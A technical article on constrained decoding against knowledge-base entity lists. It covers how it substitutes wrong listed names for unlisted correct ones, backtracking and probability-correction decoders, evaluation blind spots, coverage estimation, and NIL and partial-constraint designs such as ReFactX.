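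*WIDE* (2026), a paper on searching one kind of media with another, describes a process that may explain these triplets, which similarity between names does not. When the input gives too little evidence for choosing among the allowed tokens, the model's probabilities mostly reflect general patterns that follow from the text written so far. The constraint still requires a specific token, and the paper calls the result "forced hallucination". The last triplet about the nebula fits this description because it mentions visual perception, which had appeared only in the model's own output.

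Both kinds of error can occur on the same input. Given a sentence about a merger that brought the download site FilePlanet into a larger group, the unconstrained model invented an entity called "Merger of FilePlanet and GameSpy". The constrained model wrote "Mergers and acquisitions", which begins almost the same way, and then produced general statements, such as one saying that mergers and acquisitions are a facet of software.

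### Why a listed error is harder to notice

Software can catch invented names such as "Carol Dollard" and "Slaughter (poker)" by looking them up, because neither has an entry. "Carol Douglas" passes because she is a real American disco singer with an entry. The triplet also passes a check that employees are people and employers are organisations. A database that accepts it will record that the singer worked for PepsiCo, alongside true facts about her. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models that must write in a fixed format, highlights the same danger, which it calls "wrong answer, valid schema".

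Checking whether the name appears in the text helps only in some cases. It would catch "Douglas", which does not occur in the PepsiCo passage, but it would also reject many correct names, since a text may use "UK" where the knowledge base has "United Kingdom". It would miss the band Slaughter, because the word "Slaughter" does occur in the gunfighter passage.

The renormalised probabilities can also be misleading. In the invented example, a log of them would show 0.67 for "Douglas", which looks fairly confident. The model's original probability of 0.002 would raise suspicion, but only if the software records it. Comparing the constrained output with the unconstrained one also reveals the switch, and Šakota and West's second model relies on this comparison.

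### Going back to an earlier token

If the gunfighter was on the list under "John", the model could have found him by going back to the start of the name and trying another beginning. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a decoder that does this for code, where the list is the set of functions available in a software library.

One example is a programmer who wants to compute the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. That version no longer has the old function, matrix_rank, which linalg.matrix_rank replaced.

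| Function | Status in version 2.0 | Model's probability | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | removed | 57.44% | 0 |
| linalg.matrix_rank | available, correct | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | available, wrong | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The constraint allows the first token, "matrix", because other available functions start with it. After "matrix_", the constraint blocks "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability, and nearly all of that probability shifts to "power". The model's second choice was correct and available, but it starts with a different token, so the model could no longer select it after generating "matrix".

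For each partial output, AdapTrack estimates how much of the model's probability leads to permitted outputs. The estimate starts at 1 and falls whenever the constraint blocks a later token, and AdapTrack then recalculates the probabilities of the earlier tokens. Here the probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. The decoder keeps the token with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one, about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks another. If the constraint blocks only a little probability, the decoder nearly always keeps the token.

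Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The second version still has these functions, but under longer names that begin with "compat.v1". With the second version's list, the model DeepSeek Coder 6.7B named the right function in 5.97% of cases without a constraint, 10.98% with ordinary constrained decoding, and 50.60% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 samples of real code from GitHub, StarCoder2 7B scored 15.9%, 29.8% and 41.4% in the same three settings. On the 419 functions, AdapTrack called the language model 20% to 60% more often than ordinary constrained decoding did.

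These gains are large partly because the right function was always on the list and only its beginning had changed. The tests show that backtracking can recover listed answers, but they include no case like Carol Dollard's.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that also backtracks. When the decoder produces a forbidden sequence, it subtracts that sequence's probability from the model's distribution. It then compares the new and old probabilities of each token already written, in order. A token whose probability has not fallen stays. Any other token stays with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old. The decoder replaces the first token that fails and discards everything after it. Most of the text usually survives, whereas an older method, ASAp, starts again from the beginning after every error. The correction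 is only approximate because the decoder makes it only after meeting an error.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method by having a model write without a given vowel. Asked to explain how to tie a tie without the letter "i", the model under an ordinary constraint wrote about a "necktube" and measured it in "unches". It had probably started to write "necktie" and could not finish the word, much as happened with Carol Dollard's name. Human raters scored the quality of the ordinary constrained texts at 3.56 out of 5, texts written with the new method at 4.52, and unconstrained texts, all of which broke the rule, at 4.68. Each score is an average over only 25 texts, so small differences mean little. The new method needed 4.2 calls to the model per token of output, against 321 for ASAp.

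The gain was smaller on programming tasks, where the constraint blocked calls to nonexistent functions. A 15-billion-parameter model solved 22.1% of the tasks on the first attempt with an ordinary constraint and 25.9% with backtracking. These figures cover only the 233 tasks on which the methods produced different programs.

### Correcting the probabilities in advance

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, try to avoid the bad beginning in the first place. Their system, SHIM, multiplies the constrained probability of each allowed token t by a correction factor γ:

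corrected probability of t ∝ p_c(t | prefix) × γ(t, prefix)

The factor estimates the probability that the model would produce a permitted output if it wrote t next and then continued without a constraint.

They illustrate this with a model that writes five random binary digits, under a rule that permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. Each of the 17 permitted strings should have a probability of 1/17. Ordinary constrained decoding produces 00000 half the time, because it allows both digits at the first step and only zeros after an initial 0. The correction multiplies the probability of each first digit by the fraction of its 16 continuations that the rule permits, which is 1/16 for an initial 0 and 1 for an initial 1. The original probabilities of 1/2 become 1/32 and 1/2, which renormalise to 1/17 and 16/17.

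Calculating γ exactly would mean examining every possible continuation, so SHIM learns to estimate it. For each grammar, Özgü and colleagues generated 1,000 unconstrained outputs and recorded whether each was valid. They then fitted a small statistical model that predicts validity from the next token and the information the constraint software already keeps about the current position in the grammar. Fitting takes at most five minutes.

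They judged success by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On 12 of 14 grammars for logical formulas, the logistic-regression version of SHIM came closer to the target distribution than ordinary constrained decoding did. It was also slightly faster on these grammars, taking 2.52 seconds per output against 2.97, probably because it avoided some long detours. It also came closer to the target on three of four database queries.

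Outputs with a lower divergence better reflect the model's own preferences, but they can still be wrong. These grammars are also small compared with a tree of Wikipedia titles, which has millions of branches. A sample of 1,000 outputs would cover only a tiny fraction of them, so SHIM might have much less to learn from.

Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested a correction on a list of 5.9 million Wikipedia titles. Their decoder writes a complete name under the constraint and multiplies the values of Z from all the steps. It accepts the name with a probability equal to this product and otherwise tries again. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each output by the same product, so accepting names at this rate cancels the distortion. If the decoder accepts no name within a set number of tries,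 it draws a new batch and picks one at random, weighting each name by its product.

With a limit of four, average micro F1 on six entity tests rose from 76.8 to 80.0 for one model and from 77.6 to 78.9 for another. The scoring counted only mentions whose entity is in the knowledge base, so these tests also leave out cases where the correct answer is not listed.

### What a perfect correction would do with Carol Dollard

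All four methods aim at the same target, and some reach it only approximately. The target is the model's own distribution, limited to the permitted outputs:

P(y | x, S) = p(y | x) × 1[y ∈ S] / p(S | x)

S is the set of permitted outputs, and p(S | x) is the total probability that the unconstrained model assigns to them. The term 1[y ∈ S] is 1 if the output y is permitted and 0 if it is not. The constraint doesn't change the relative odds of any two permitted outputs. An output that names Carol Dollard is not in S, so its probability is zero even if the correction is perfect. SHIM's formula gives the same result, because a blocked token's probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

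In the next table, we apply the target to the invented probabilities from the start of this example. We assume that everything the model writes after the steps shown there is listed, and that any output beginning with PepsiCo contains only facts about the company.

| Output | Ordinary constrained decoding | Perfect correction |
|---|---|---|
| A triplet about Carol Dollard | 0 | 0 |
| A triplet about Carol Douglas | 0.63 | 0.03 |
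| A triplet about another listed Carol | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Only facts about PepsiCo | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.32 |

With the correction, the model is likely to leave an answer out where it would probably have substituted a wrong one. This is an improvement if wrong entries do more harm than missing ones, but Carol Dollard's employer is still missing. A corrected decoder can find the gunfighter, however, if the list contains him as John Horton Slaughter and the model gives that name a reasonable probability.

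Even the change from substitution to omission depends on the model. It happens here because leaving the fact out was more probable than writing "Carol Douglas". A model trained only on texts whose facts are all listed may give omissions a very low probability. If the last two outputs in the table each had an original probability of 0.0001, Carol Douglas would still be the most likely result after a perfect correction. Šakota and West searched with ten beams and still got Carol Douglas, possibly because their model gave little probability to omitting the fact.

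Corrections also take longest when the right answer is unlisted. In the invented example, the permitted outputs hold only 6.2% of the model's original probability, so Ye and colleagues' decoder would need about 16 attempts on average to accept one, if attempts were unlimited. With the lower probabilities for omission, it would need more than 300.

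## Measuring what the constraint removes and what it costs

A hard constraint removes all invented names from the output. To decide whether to use one, a team also needs to know how many correct facts it removed and how many wrong listed facts replaced them. The usual test scores don't count the lost correct facts, and they often don't count the wrong replacements either.

### Running the model with and without the constraint

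The measurement starts from a random sample of the inputs the system receives, including repeats and inputs with nothing to extract. A reader who has not seen the model's output or the knowledge base writes down every correct answer for each input, then checks whether the knowledge base lists each one. These answers are the reference, and coverage is the share of them that the knowledge base lists.

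The model then processes every input twice, once with the constraint and once without it. The prompt, search method, beam width and any reasoning before the answer must be the same in both runs. A labeller marks each output as true or false and as listed or unlisted, and adds to the reference any true output that the reader missed.

In extraction, "true" has to mean that the text supports the fact. Šakota and West gave their annotators the example "President Biden is a politician born in Pennsylvania, USA in 1942". Annotators should accept that Pennsylvania is in the United States, which the sentence implies, but reject the triplet naming Biden as president of the United States, because the sentence doesn't give the country he is president of. Under this rule, the triplet classing Carol Douglas as a human counts as false for the PepsiCo passage, which never mentions her.

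Triplets that state a correct fact in unlisted wording, such as "PepsiCo produces Pepsi", need a separate label. The constraint fixes the wording, but a table of synonyms might too.

The last step is to find out what the model did with each unlisted fact. The constraint always keeps the fact out of the output, but the model may have either skipped it or written something wrong in its place. Matching wrong triplets to missing facts by eye works for Carol Douglas but not for the triplets about visual perception in the nebula passage. Adding the missing names to the prefix tree and running the model again is more reliable. If a wrong triplet disappears, it was probably a substitution error. This check is easy to run, although under beam search a few outputs may change for other reasons.

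### An invented sample of 20 facts

Suppose a sample of texts states 20 facts, of which 15 are listed, so coverage is 0.75. The labels might come out like this:

| | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| True and listed | 9 | 12 |
| True and listed, but in other words | 3 | 0 |
| True and unlisted | 4 | 0 |
| False and listed | 2 | 5 |
| False and unlisted | 3 | 0 |
| **Triplets written** | **21** | **17** |
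| Listed facts missing | 3 | 3 |
| Unlisted facts missing | 1 | 5 |

The constraint corrected the wording of three facts and removed three invented ones, but it also removed four true facts. If three of the five false triplets in the right-hand column disappear once the missing names are added to the tree, those three are substitution errors, and the other two unlisted facts are omissions.

Whether the constraint looks good depends on which facts the scorer counts. In the first two rows below, the scorer counts all 20 facts and accepts any wording. In the last two, it counts only the 15 listed facts and requires the exact names, as most published tests do.

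| Reference and mode | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 facts, without constraint | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All 20 facts, with constraint | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 15 listed facts, without constraint | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 15 listed facts, with constraint | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The constraint appears to lower F1 by 13 points or raise it by 25, depending on how the same outputs are scored. The stricter scoring suits a database that can store only existing entries, but a team that could use the unlisted facts needs scoring that credits them.

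### SynthIE on 50 Wikipedia passages

Šakota and West directly compared the two modes on real text. They used SynthIE, the small 2023 model that also produced the outputs about Carol Dollard, the gunfighter Slaughter and the Boomerang Nebula. They took 50 random Wikipedia passages of at most four sentences and recorded which kinds of error occurred in each.

The table gives the share of passages with at least one error of each kind, with 95% intervals. The last column is calculated here from the published intervals, assuming the two runs are independent.

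| Error in the passage's output | Without constraint | With constraint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity or relation not in the knowledge base | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.72 ± 0.11 |
| Triplets unrelated to the text | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.60 ± 0.11 | +0.34 ± 0.16 |
| Entity mistaken for one with a similar name | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | +0.06 ± 0.08 |
| Incomplete set of triplets | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | +0.10 ± 0.14 |
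| Wrong facts about the right entities | 0.46 ± 0.13 | 0.36 ± 0.11 | −0.10 ± 0.17 |
| Triplets all centred on one entity | 0.34 ± 0.11 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | −0.18 ± 0.14 |

The data clearly show that unlisted names disappeared and unrelated triplets became much more common. Sets centred on one entity probably became less common too, though perhaps only because unrelated triplets brought in other entities. The remaining three differences could be due to chance. Mistaken identities like Carol Douglas's occurred in four or five passages with the constraint and one or two without it, which is too few to show a rise.

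Because both modes ran on the same passages, a paired comparison would probably give narrower intervals. It uses only the inputs on which exactly one mode is right. The standard error of the difference is at most the square root of the number of these inputs, divided by the total number of inputs. With 42 such inputs out of 200, the standard error is at most 6.5/200, or about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of at most about ±6 points.

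The fall from 0.72 to zero is only partly a gain, because this category includes correct facts as well as invented ones. For the PepsiCo passage, the unconstrained model correctly named Carol Dollard's employer, but it also wrote that she appears in a "Gladwell Encyclopedic Dictionary", a title it seems to have made up from the name of the journalist she was talking to. Šakota and West do not report how many of the unlisted triplets were true.

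The figures for incomplete sets have a similar gap, because the definition covers outputs that lack "some correct triplets" but does not specify whether a true, unlisted fact counts as correct. If annotators followed the task and looked only for listed facts, they would not have marked the constrained output for the PepsiCo passage as incomplete for omitting Carol Dollard's employer.

### Deleting entities from the knowledge base

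In a second experiment, Šakota and West deliberately created unlisted facts. They took 10,000 synthetic texts whose facts were all listed. For a random 40%, they deleted up to three entities from the knowledge base, then removed every triplet containing those entities from the reference answers. A perfect system would output only the remaining facts.

SynthIE's micro scores, in percent, were:

| Texts and mode | Precision | Recall | F1 |
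|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, with constraint | 45.90 ± 1.03 | 39.67 ± 0.83 | 42.56 ± 0.88 |
| Untouched, without constraint | 45.98 ± 1.17 | 35.00 ± 0.88 | 39.75 ± 0.96 |
| Altered, with constraint | 13.57 ± 0.92 | 40.41 ± 1.85 | 20.31 ± 1.20 |
| Altered, without constraint | 15.18 ± 0.98 | 34.54 ± 1.73 | 21.09 ± 1.19 |

On unaltered texts, the constraint raised recall by almost five points and left precision unchanged. On altered texts, the constrained model's precision was less than a third as high, but its recall was nearly the same.

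Recall stayed level because the deleted facts were no longer in the reference. Suppose a text states ten facts and the model finds four, so recall is 0.40. Someone deletes entities that appear in five of the facts, including two that the model had found. The constrained model can now give only the other two, but the reference has also shrunk to five, and recall is still 2/5 = 0.40. To measure recall against everything the text states, the deleted facts have to go back into the denominator:

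recall over all facts = reported recall × share of facts still in the reference

The paper does not give that share, but it can be estimated from the precision and recall scores. Both have the number of correct triplets as their numerator, so precision divided by recall is the number of reference facts per triplet written. For the unconstrained model, this is 45.98/35.00 = 1.31 on untouched texts and 15.18/34.54 = 0.44 on altered ones. This model does not use the knowledge base, so the deletions cannot change what it writes. Since the altered texts were selected at random, the reference must have shrunk to about 0.44/1.31, or one third, of its original size. Deleting a few entities removes so many facts because most triplets in these texts involve one or two central entities.

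With that estimate, the scores convert into counts for every 100 facts that the texts originally stated. Rounding makes one row differ by one.

| Texts and mode | Triplets written | Correct, still listed | Correct, deleted from the reference | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, with constraint | 86 | 40 | none deleted | 47 |
| Untouched, without constraint | 76 | 35 | none deleted | 41 |
| Altered, with constraint | 100 | 14 | 0 | 86 |
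| Altered, without constraint | 76 | 12 | 23 | 41 |

When most of the facts became unavailable, the constrained model wrote at least as much as before, and perhaps slightly more, while its wrong triplets rose from about 47 to 86. This is good evidence that substitution is common, at least for a model trained to extract everything. The unconstrained model wrote the same kind of output as before, but its precision was lower on altered texts because two thirds of its correct triplets now counted as errors.

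Reported recall on altered texts is 40% with the constraint and 35% without it. Measured against everything the texts state, recall would be about 14% with the constraint and 35% without it, and precision would be about 14% with it and 46% without.

Šakota and West's scoring suits their task, where a system should leave out anything the knowledge base cannot hold, but it does not measure how much information the constraint discards. The deletions are also far more severe than most real gaps, so the size of the loss does not generalize to other data.

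### Test sets built from the knowledge base they test

The same blind spot affects any test whose reference answers all come from the knowledge base that supplies the permitted outputs. Coverage is then complete by construction, however many true facts the knowledge base lacks. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) makes a related criticism of earlier studies of whether language models can fill gaps in knowledge bases. Many of them tested the models on facts sampled from the knowledge base, which are by definition not gaps.

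What a test misses depends on how its builders treat an unlisted answer:

| Treatment of unlisted answers | Does recall fall when the constraint blocks them? | Does precision fall when the model substitutes? | Correct unlisted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the whole text or question | no | no | does not arise |
| Keep the text, remove the fact from the reference | no | yes | counts as wrong |
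| Keep both | yes | yes | counts as correct |

The REBEL texts used for GenIE and the questions written from YAGO belong in the first row, and the entity-removal test belongs in the second. A team that has only one of these kinds of score can still correct the recall by multiplying recall on listed facts by coverage on its own inputs. For example, if recall on listed facts is 0.80 and coverage is 0.70, recall over all facts will be about 0.56. Precision in the first row can't be corrected this way, because it depends on how often the model substitutes a listed answer for a correct one that isn't listed.

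*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) uses the third design for question answering. For each question, it deletes a random share of the stored facts needed to reach the answer but keeps the answer in the reference. One of the systems tested, Think-on-Graph, lets a language model follow stored facts from one entity to the next. On WebQSP, a set of questions with answers in the knowledge base Freebase, deleting 40% of the needed facts lowered Think-on-Graph's accuracy from 76.9% to 63.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 86.2% to 78.6% with GPT-5.5.

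GPT-5.5 scored 79.1% on the same questions with no knowledge base, so the knowledge base no longer helped the stronger model once 40% of the needed facts were gone. These results show how gaps affect systems that search stored facts without masking tokens. A hard constraint could do worse. El Khatib and Difallah point out that random deletion may not resemble real gaps, which vary between kinds of entity and are more common among obscure entities.

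Human-written reference answers can also be incomplete. To score systems on Wikipedia text, Šakota and West pooled the triplets proposed by five models and asked annotators which ones the text expressed, telling them to ignore any fact that no model had proposed. Against this reference, constrained SynthIE had a precision of 6.7% (± 3.9) and a recall of 13.3% (± 10.2), far below its scores on synthetic text. Its true recall can only be lower, because the reference omits facts that all five models missed.

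Šakota and West argue that the missing facts do not change the ranking of the models. This is true of recall, because every model's number of correct triplets is divided by the same larger total, but the ranking by F1 can change. Suppose the pool has 15 correct facts. Model A writes ten triplets, all correct, and model B writes 25, of which 15 are correct. A leads with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.75. If the texts contain 15 more facts that neither model found, A drops to 0.50 and B to 0.55. A comparison of constrained and unconstrained decoding therefore needs a reference that combines facts a person has extracted from the text with the outputs of both modes.

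### Estimating coverage for one's own inputs

The reference from the two-run procedure also gives an estimate of coverage, and a team can make this estimate before it has a working model. If 80% of the answers are listed, the 95% interval is about ±5.5 percentage points with 200 independent answers and about ±2.8 with 800. Facts from the same text tend to be listed or unlisted together, so the real interval is wider. The sample is large enough once the interval lies clearly above or below the break-even coverage.

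For extraction, coverage should be measured over whole triplets. If 90% of entity mentions and 95% of relations are listed, and gaps occur independently, the model can write only 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 77%, of triplets.

The lookup must use the list in the prefix tree, which is often much smaller than the knowledge base it came from. Šakota and West's list has 888 relations and 2.6 million entities, all of which have English Wikipedia pages. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikidata has about 113 million entities, so a person can easily have a Wikidata entry but not be on the list.

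Automatic lookup can miss entries that exist and match names to the wrong entries. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) searched Wikidata for 2,000 names and found an exact match for 24% and a similar name for another 6.5%. Counting only exact matches could miss about a fifth of the entries that exist. An exact match may also be a namesake, as with the band Slaughter, so a person should check at least part of the sample.

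Readers overlook facts too, and a method from ecology can estimate how many. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes it in a survey of ways to measure gaps. If a biologist marks and releases seven fish, and 40% of a later catch has marks, the pond holds about 7/0.40, or 17, fish. The same calculation works for two readers working separately, with the first reader's facts in place of the marked fish. If one reader finds 40 facts, the other finds 35, and 28 are the same, the texts contain about 40 × 35/28 = 50 facts. Together the readers found 47, so about three are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both readers tend to notice the same obvious facts.

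The survey covers a related estimate for a whole class of entities, such as all the paintings by one artist. It treats each edit to Wikidata as a random draw from the real world:

estimated total = D / (1 − f₁/n)

D is the number of entities of that class already in the knowledge base, n is the number that people edited in a given period, and f₁ is the number edited exactly once. If nearly all the edited entities were edited only once, many more are probably missing. With 8,000 entries, 1,000 edited and 200 of those edited once, the estimated total is 10,000, so the knowledge base holds 80% of the class. In tests on eight Wikidata classes, the estimates converged to the true number for five.

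These estimates count every entity once, so coverage on real inputs may be higher if those inputs mostly mention well-known entities, and lower if they mostly mention obscure or new ones.

### How incomplete Wikidata and similar bases are

No one can say what share of all true facts Wikidata contains, because the total is not well defined. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Einstein's hobbies, which included playing the violin, though it is unclear whether going for walks should count. Published estimates therefore compare a knowledge base with something more limited, such as a body of text, a set of questions or the output of a language model.

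The closest comparison to an extraction task in the survey by Razniewski and colleagues concerns DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia. Researchers used software to extract statements from the whole of English Wikipedia and checked them against it:

| | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia's vocabulary can express the statement | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| DBpedia contains the statement | 18% | 23% | 59% |

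The first row roughly corresponds to coverage under an entity-level constraint, and the second to coverage under a fact-level one. Both are low, even though DBpedia and the statements come from the same encyclopedia. Many of the extracted statements are vague or trivial, so coverage of the facts a user wants should be higher. "Partly" means, for example, that DBpedia has only a more general relation.

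Missing relations, like missing entities, can limit what a knowledge base can express. The survey reports that popular knowledge bases could express between 13 and 126 of the 163 relations sampled from a few Wikipedia articles.

The survey reports that question-answering systems using only a knowledge base correctly answered 26% to 43% of the questions in four public sets, while systems using text answered 45% to 62%. Some failures came from the systems rather than from gaps in the knowledge base, so the share of answers it listed was probably higher than the first range. Coverage has also improved, as the number of old search-engine questions that Wikidata and DBpedia could answer rose steadily from 2003 to 2020.

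The newest comparisons use language models to look for missing entities. In the GPTKB project, researchers ask a model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every entity in the answer, and so on through millions of entities. They then check how many of these are in Wikidata.

| Version | Model | Absent from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| GPTKB, 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 63% |
| GPTKB 1.5, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 57% |
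| GPTKB 2.0, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 36.8% |

The first two figures are averages over successive steps away from the starting point. The 2026 figure comes from *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) and is based on a random sample of 1,000 entities.

The model invented some of the absent entities. For the 2024 version, web searches confirmed only 74% of entities. Even if every unconfirmed entity was among those absent from Wikidata, real entities would still make up 37 of the 63 points. For the 2026 version, the companion paper *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that human checkers confirmed 96% of 200 sampled entities. By the same reasoning, real entities make up at least 33 of the 36.8 points, allowing for sampling error.

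The versions used different models and explored different numbers of entities, so the falling percentages are not evidence that Wikidata is filling up. Wikidata's coverage drops sharply with distance from well-known topics. In the 2024 study, 78% of the entities GPT-4o mini named in the first five steps were in Wikidata. By the tenth step, little more than 20% were, although web searches still confirmed about 70%.

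Wikidata's size is a poor guide to its coverage of any one subject. Ghosh and colleagues count 45.5 million entries for scholarly articles, more than a third of the total. The 2024 GPTKB has tens of thousands of triplets about art styles and hobbies, for which Wikidata has no relations, according to the GPTKB paper. Wikidata may list nearly every name a system needs for text about famous companies but lack most of those it needs for local news or staff biographies.

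## Letting the system decline or answer outside the list

A team whose knowledge base lacks many correct answers can loosen the constraint instead of removing it. The designs below are ordered roughly from tightest to loosest. They differ most in whether they drop a correct unlisted answer, flag it for a person to check, or let it through.

### Adding a "none of these" option

The smallest change is to add one entry to the list, NIL, which means no other entry is right. The idea comes from entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text (a mention) to its entry in a knowledge base.

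*Learn to Not Link* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of mention that a system should label NIL instead of linking to an entry. Some refer to an entity missing from the knowledge base. For example, a news report names the journalist Peter Blackburn, but the Peter Blackburns in Wikipedia are a bishop, a politician and a badminton player. Others are ordinary phrases that happen to match a title. A text about the "householder" stage of Hindu life refers to neither the novel nor the film called *The Householder*.

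Linkers choose NIL in one of two ways. Some treat it as an extra candidate and learn when to pick it. Others score how well each candidate fits the text and return the best one, or NIL if no score reaches a threshold. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5.

The best threshold depends on the costs w of a wrong answer and m of a missing one. If the best candidate has a probability p of being right, returning it costs w(1 − p) on average and returning NIL costs m. The system should therefore answer only when

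p > 1 − m/w

If a wrong answer is twice as bad as a missing one, the threshold for p is 0.5. This works only if p measures how often such answers are right. A renormalised probability does not measure this, and Carol Douglas's would pass the threshold.

NIL is harder to add to a prefix tree. If the NIL branch starts only at the root, the model must choose NIL before writing "Carol", when nothing has yet shown that the name is missing. Adding a NIL branch at every node would let the model write "Carol" and then NIL, but a model that has never seen such a sequence will give it almost no probability. The builder can easily make training examples by deleting some entities from the list and putting NIL at the point where each deleted name leaves the tree.

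Zhu and colleagues also used deletion to build NEL, a dataset for testing this skill. They collected about 10,000 Wikipedia passages containing ambiguous names, and three annotators chose the right candidate for each name or marked that none fitted. The researchers then removed the right candidate from a random 10% of the mentions that had one. In the finished dataset, 33.6% of the 9,924 mentions have no correct candidate.

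Only 17% of the NIL mentions in NEL refer to a missing entity, and the rest are ordinary phrases like "householder". A high NIL score on NEL therefore mostly measures whether a linker can distinguish phrases from names, rather than whether it can detect that a name like Carol Dollard has no entry. The best linker correctly returned NIL for 89.2% of the mentions without a candidate and found the right entity for 87.0% of the others. For GENRE, which generates names instead of scoring candidates, the figures were 62.8% and 54.0%.

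### What false NILs cost

A linker that can return NIL will sometimes do so when the right entry is on the list, which lowers recall. Zhu and colleagues do not count these false NILs separately, but their results on AIDA, a set of news reports, give some idea of how many there are. They tested each linker once on listed mentions only, with no threshold, and once on all mentions, with NIL allowed.

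| Linker | Listed mentions, no NIL | Listed mentions, NIL allowed | Unlisted mentions, NIL allowed | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reading | 82.6% | 64.5% | 69.6% | 0.79 |
| Separate reading, with types | 83.3% | 76.0% | 66.4% | 0.90 |
| Joint reading | 87.5% | 83.1% | 45.2% | 0.91 |
| Joint reading, with types | 88.2% | 84.4% | 58.5% | 0.94 |

A linker with separate reading turns the text and the entry into separate vectors and compares them, while one with joint reading processes both together. Linkers "with types" also predict the type of each mention, such as film or album.

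The last column applies the earlier break-even reasoning to NIL. Let l be the accuracy a linker loses on listed mentions and n its accuracy on unlisted ones. If a correct NIL counts as much as a correct link, the option raises overall accuracy when coverage c is below n / (n + l). The weakest linker benefits only when coverage is below 80%, but the strongest linker benefits even at 93%. These figures are rough because the two tests also used different training settings, which may explain part of the accuracy loss.

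Two examples show both kinds of error. One passage mentions *Home Before Dark*, a 1997 film with no English Wikipedia article. Only the joint reader with types returned NIL, while the other three linkers chose an album of the same name. Another passage mentions the album *Gates of Heaven*, which has an article. The joint reader with types found it, the joint reader without types returned a false NIL, and the other two linkers chose a documentary film.

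Linkers need NIL examples in their training data. When Zhu and colleagues left them all out, accuracy on unlisted mentions collapsed, but including a quarter of the ordinary-phrase examples restored most of it. The labels also need checking, because a linker trained on false NILs learns to return them. In a sample of 300 AIDA mentions labelled NIL, the researchers found 50 errors, including "EU" in a headline about the European Union.

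An entity linker starts from a mention in the text, such as "Carol Dollard". If it returns NIL (no matching entry), the name is still available, and a person can decide whether to create an entry. In closed information extraction, the model generates the name itself, so NIL replaces it, and a triplet like (NIL, employer, PepsiCo) doesn't identify the employee. To preserve the answer, such a system needs to copy the original words next to the label.

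### Constraining only the quoted facts

ReFactX, a system by Pozzi and colleagues, leaves most of the output unconstrained. Its prompt instructs the model to reason in ordinary text and to write the command "Fact:" whenever it needs evidence. This command turns on a constraint that makes the model write one complete fact from a tree of 800 million Wikidata facts. The constraint turns off when the fact ends.

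When asked when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model quotes two facts, that the director is Danny Boyle and that he was born on 20 October 1956, and then answers. In another example, the model gets Boyle's birth date wrong without the constraint (15 September 1960) and right with it. The tree includes dates and numbers, which GenIE cannot output. The tree takes up 95 gigabytes on disk and adds 1.3% to the time needed to generate 4,000 tokens.

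When quoting a fact, the model can still replace an unlisted name with a wrong listed one, but it then returns to free text and can recognise that the fact is about someone else. The prompt instructs the model to base its final answer on quoted facts and to say "I don't know" if none supports an answer.

Pozzi and colleagues ran the same models with the same prompt but without the tree. The table converts their percentages for Llama 3.3 70B into numbers of questions. Another copy of that model judged the answers. "No answer" includes replies of "I don't know" and runs that reached the 1,000-token limit, because the paper does not separate them.

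| Question set | Tree | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (200) | yes | 162 | 11 | 27 | 81.0% | 93.6% |
| | no | 113 | 71 | 16 | 56.5% | 61.4% |
| Mintaka (200) | yes | 112 | 10 | 78 | 56.0% | 91.8% |
| | no | 164 | 32 | 4 | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| WebQSP (200) | yes | 127 | 22 | 51 | 63.5% | 85.2% |
| | no | 161 | 35 | 4 | 80.5% | 82.1% |
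| Bank (278) | yes | 119 | 119 | 40 | 42.8% | 50.0% |
| | no | 51 | 170 | 57 | 18.3% | 23.1% |

ReFactX is clearly better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine several facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and on Bank, whose questions concern private company data that is unlikely to be in the model's training data. On Mintaka and WebQSP, the model could already answer most of the questions, and ReFactX lost many right answers while avoiding fewer wrong ones. Under the earlier rule, ReFactX is the better choice only if a wrong answer is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a missing one for Mintaka, or about 3.6 times as bad for WebQSP.

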